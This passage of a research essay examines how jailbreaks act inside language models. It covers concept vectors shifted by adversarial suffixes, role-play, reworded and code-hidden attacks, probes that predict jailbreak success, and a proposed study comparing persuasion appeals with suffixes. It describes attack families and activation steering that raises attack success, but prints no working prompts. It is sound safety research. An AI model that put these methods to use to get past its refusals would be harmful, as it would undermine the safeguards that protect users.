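More direct evidence of a link between meaning and search comes from concept vectors. In *From Stories to Features* (October 2026), Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, they had language models write 1,000 stories about each side, matched in setting, language and genre. They then ran the stories through a second set of models and took the difference between the average activations for the two sides, much as Arditi and colleagues had done to find the refusal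 direction.

They checked the names by using the vectors to search ordinary chats and web pages, and found at least one clear example of every concept. Adding a vector to a model's activations also usually pushed its writing towards the concept.

They then used a faster version of GCG to make suffixes for 620 harmful requests to each of three models. For each concept, they measured how the suffixes changed the average activations at the last token before the reply. The suffixes contained no readable argument, but they moved activations towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3-8B, the concepts with the largest shifts included going along with hypothetical framing and fulfilling requests in cipher. In Gemma 2 9B, they included disclosing secrets during role-play, yielding to gradual escalation and softening a prohibition to keep a friendly relationship.

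These names closely resemble the main families of semantic jailbreak. A nonsense suffix might therefore put a model into a state similar to the one a well-told story produces.

A simpler explanation is that many of these pairs contrast a character who refuses with one who complies, so their vectors probably share a component that represents refusal. A suffix that weakened refusal would then shift activations along all of them, even if it had nothing to do with role-play or ciphers. The vectors also overlap heavily in general. In Qwen, the vectors for warmth and empathy have a similarity of 0.94, so a push purely towards warmth would register almost as strongly on the empathy vector. Six directions account for about two-thirds of a typical vector. For this reason, Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a large reading may come from a related concept.

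To test whether these shifts caused the harmful replies, the researchers took the five concepts that had shifted most at a chosen layer and pushed the activations back towards the safe side of each. As a control, they pushed equally hard in random directions. The table gives the average harmfulness of the replies to 520 of the requests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | With the suffix | After the push towards safe concepts | After a random push |
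|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

In Qwen, the concept vectors cut harmfulness by 85%, compared with 28% for random directions. The effect was smaller but clear in Llama, and almost absent in Gemma. Activity along these directions can therefore affect whether a model complies, at least in Qwen and Llama.

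That doesn't prove that the suffix works by activating the concepts. A strong push towards refusal might stop a jailbreak however the jailbreak worked. Activations can also move towards a concept with an alarming name while the model still refuses. Gemma's largest shift was about the same size as Llama's, but its suffixes succeeded on only 10% of requests, compared with 38% for Llama.

A stronger test would add the suffix's shift to a request with no suffix. If the model complied, the shift would be enough to cause the jailbreak. Researchers could then remove the part of the shift that represents general refusal and see whether the named concepts still had any effect.

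The vectors may contain more than refusal. Unlike adding the refusal direction, the push towards safe concepts rarely made models refuse harmless prompts (at most 0.6% of replies). However, the researchers changed activations at only one token, and a stronger intervention might have caused more refusals.

### Similar wording, different mechanisms

Two jailbreaks that read alike can work differently inside a model. *HARC* compared three kinds of attack on Llama 3.1 8B by measuring the model's separate signals for harmfulness and refusal before it began to reply. When a prompt told the model to play a character without rules, the harmfulness signal stayed high and the refusal signal fell. When another language model reworded the request to seem innocent, the harmfulness signal fell but the refusal signal stayed active. Hiding the request in computer code suppressed both signals.

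The first two attacks are both fluent, and a reader might call both persuasion, but a detector that reads the harmfulness signal at the end of the prompt should catch the role-play and miss the reworded request. The signal returned once the model began writing its answer, so a detector could check for it again then.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested a much wider range of attacks, applying 35 methods to 300 harmful requests. Some earlier work had suggested that all jailbreaks might rely on the same internal features. Kirch and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether each attempt would succeed. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on methods seen in training for three of the five models, and at least 70% of the time for the other two. On unseen methods, average accuracy was typically below 70%,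 and individual probes often did worse than guessing.

Weakened safety signals may be only part of why jailbreaks succeed. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) traced how computation flowed through Llama 2 7B for 30 pairs of prompts. Jailbreaks were more likely to succeed when more of the computation took a different path. Blocking them by changing particular features proved difficult, and the sample was small, but the result suggests that researchers should look at more than the strength of refusal.

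### A proposed joint study

The study proposed here would test whether a persuasive message and a nonsense suffix change a model in the same way, and whether the same messages sway both models and people.

Researchers would choose several hundred requests that models sometimes refuse, preferably ones that do little harm if granted, such as a request for an insult. They would write a version of each request for every persuasion principle. Two people who had not written the prompts would label the principle in each one, and the researchers would drop any prompt the two labelled differently. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) provides a possible coding scheme, with 14 strategies matched to Cialdini's principles and other lists. The labellers would also check that the rewording had not made the request itself milder, because Jordan found that such changes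 can remove nearly all refusals.

Each persuasive version would have a neutral control of the same length, with the extra text in the same place. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* had no such controls. It compared one plain request with seven persuasive versions and counted a success if any of the seven worked. On Phi-4, the success rate rose from 0.8% to 29.4%. If the attempts were independent, seven tries at the plain request would have succeeded 5.3% of the time, so part of the increase came from trying more often. Without neutral rewrites, it is unclear how much of the rest came from persuasion and how much from rewording.

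**Compare the internal shifts.** For an appeal to authority, the shift would be

d_authority = average activations with the appeal − average activations with its neutral control.

For a suffix, it would be

d_suffix = average activations with the optimised suffix − average activations with a random string of the same length.

Suppose the first of three numbers represents refusal, and the two shifts are (−4, 3, 0) and (−4, 0, 3). Their similarity, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, is 16/25 = 0.64, but only because both attacks weakened refusal. With refusal removed, the shifts become (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the similarity falls to zero. The original 0.64 could therefore be mistaken for good evidence of a shared mechanism.

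The comparison would also need many prompts. When Scherbakov and colleagues used only eight stories for each side, two vectors for the same concept had a similarity of 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the similarity was above 0.9. In a small study, noise could easily look like a difference in mechanism.

**Interventions can test causes.** *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) provides a close model for this step. The researchers asked models trivia questions and added a note saying that either a "verified source" or a user who claimed expertise endorsed the same wrong answer. The note citing the source changed 45 to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models, and notes that sounded more authoritative generally had more effect. The researchers then calculated one direction for the source's influence and another for the user's, and removed each in turn. The table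 shows the change in how often models gave the wrong answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | When a source endorsed it | When a user endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

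The two directions had similarities between 0.90 and 0.99, yet removing them had very different effects. A high similarity between an appeal and a suffix would therefore not prove that they work the same way. The effects were not fully separate, however, since removing the source direction in OLMo 3.1 reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did.

The joint study would make the same swap with jailbreaks. It would remove the authority shift from prompts with a suffix, remove the suffix shift from prompts with an appeal to authority, and include random directions as a control.

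| Possible explanation | Similarity after taking out refusal | Effect of removing the authority shift |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks use the same mechanism | Stays high | Weakens both |
| They weaken refusal by different routes | Falls close to zero | Mainly weakens the appeal to authority |
| The model represents authority but doesn't act on it | Could be high or low | Weakens neither |

Kumar and Chopra have already found something like the last result. In Gemma 4, a direction tracked whether someone had endorsed an answer, but changing that direction did not reliably change the model's behavior.

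Researchers would rank the appeals by how much they raised compliance in each model, then compare that ranking with published experiments on people. Seven principles are too few for a good comparison, because a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. Dozens of specific wordings would be better, if suitable human data existed for them. The human experiments should measure whether people granted a request, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that the best strategies for changing opinions weren't the best for getting signatures.

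The most useful cues would affect people and models differently. If the inheritance argument is right, a cue that sways people but is rare in writing should have little effect on models. A study limited to well-known principles of persuasion could not test that prediction.

### Names, mechanisms and misuse

One objection is that researchers can always find a meaningful name for a result after seeing it. Scherbakov and colleagues fixed their list of concepts in advance, but they picked out the largest of 1,036 shifts afterwards. In Llama, these included shifts towards "exclusive design" and "innocence", which have no obvious connection with jailbreaks. But the names aren't arbitrary, because five safety-related concepts each appeared in four of the six lists of largest shifts. A joint study could answer much of this objection by predicting which concepts would shift and testing the predictions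 on new suffixes.

Even a widely used name like "refusal direction" can be misleading. Zhao and colleagues tested models by asking them whether a request could cause harm. A reader on LessWrong questioned this test, pointing out that models pushed along the refusal direction mostly still answered "No", whereas a model that was truly refusing would decline to answer. The reply was that "refusal" mainly describes what the direction does, and that the direction may simply produce the words models use when they refuse.

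Researchers can test a name for a direction by checking whether rival names fit. A note from a verified source also sounds positive and confident, so Kumar and Chopra checked whether their authority direction only tracked emotional tone. The direction barely overlapped with tone, and removing tone did not reduce agreement with the source. This rules out one plausible alternative, though it doesn't prove that "authority" is the right name.

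The comparison with people is harder, because similar behaviour can have different causes. Researchers can remove a direction from a model and see what changes, but they have no equivalent test for people. Even a close match between the two rankings would therefore be evidence of similar susceptibility, but much weaker evidence of a similar mechanism. Given such a match, a developer could still use research on people to decide which appeals to test first.

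Better explanations could also help attackers. Kirch and colleagues used their probes to change models' activations. Pushing them in one direction nearly doubled the success rate of harmful requests, while pushing them in the other protected models about as well as additional safety training.

The risk depends on what researchers publish. An attacker needs a model's weights to change its activations, and anyone with the weights can already erase the refusal direction. Publishing how internal shifts work therefore gives such an attacker little new information, while developers can use that information to protect models that outsiders reach only through a chat window. In tests, the training that *HARC* proposed cut the average success rate of attacks by more than three quarters in two models.

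A list of the most effective wordings is more dangerous, because anyone can paste them into a chat. Researchers could publish average results for each principle, share the prompts only with developers and use low-risk requests wherever possible. Withholding the prompts would make the work harder for other scientists to check, and results from requests for insults might not apply to requests for weapons. But most of the study's value lies in comparing conditions, which doesn't depend on releasing prompts that work.
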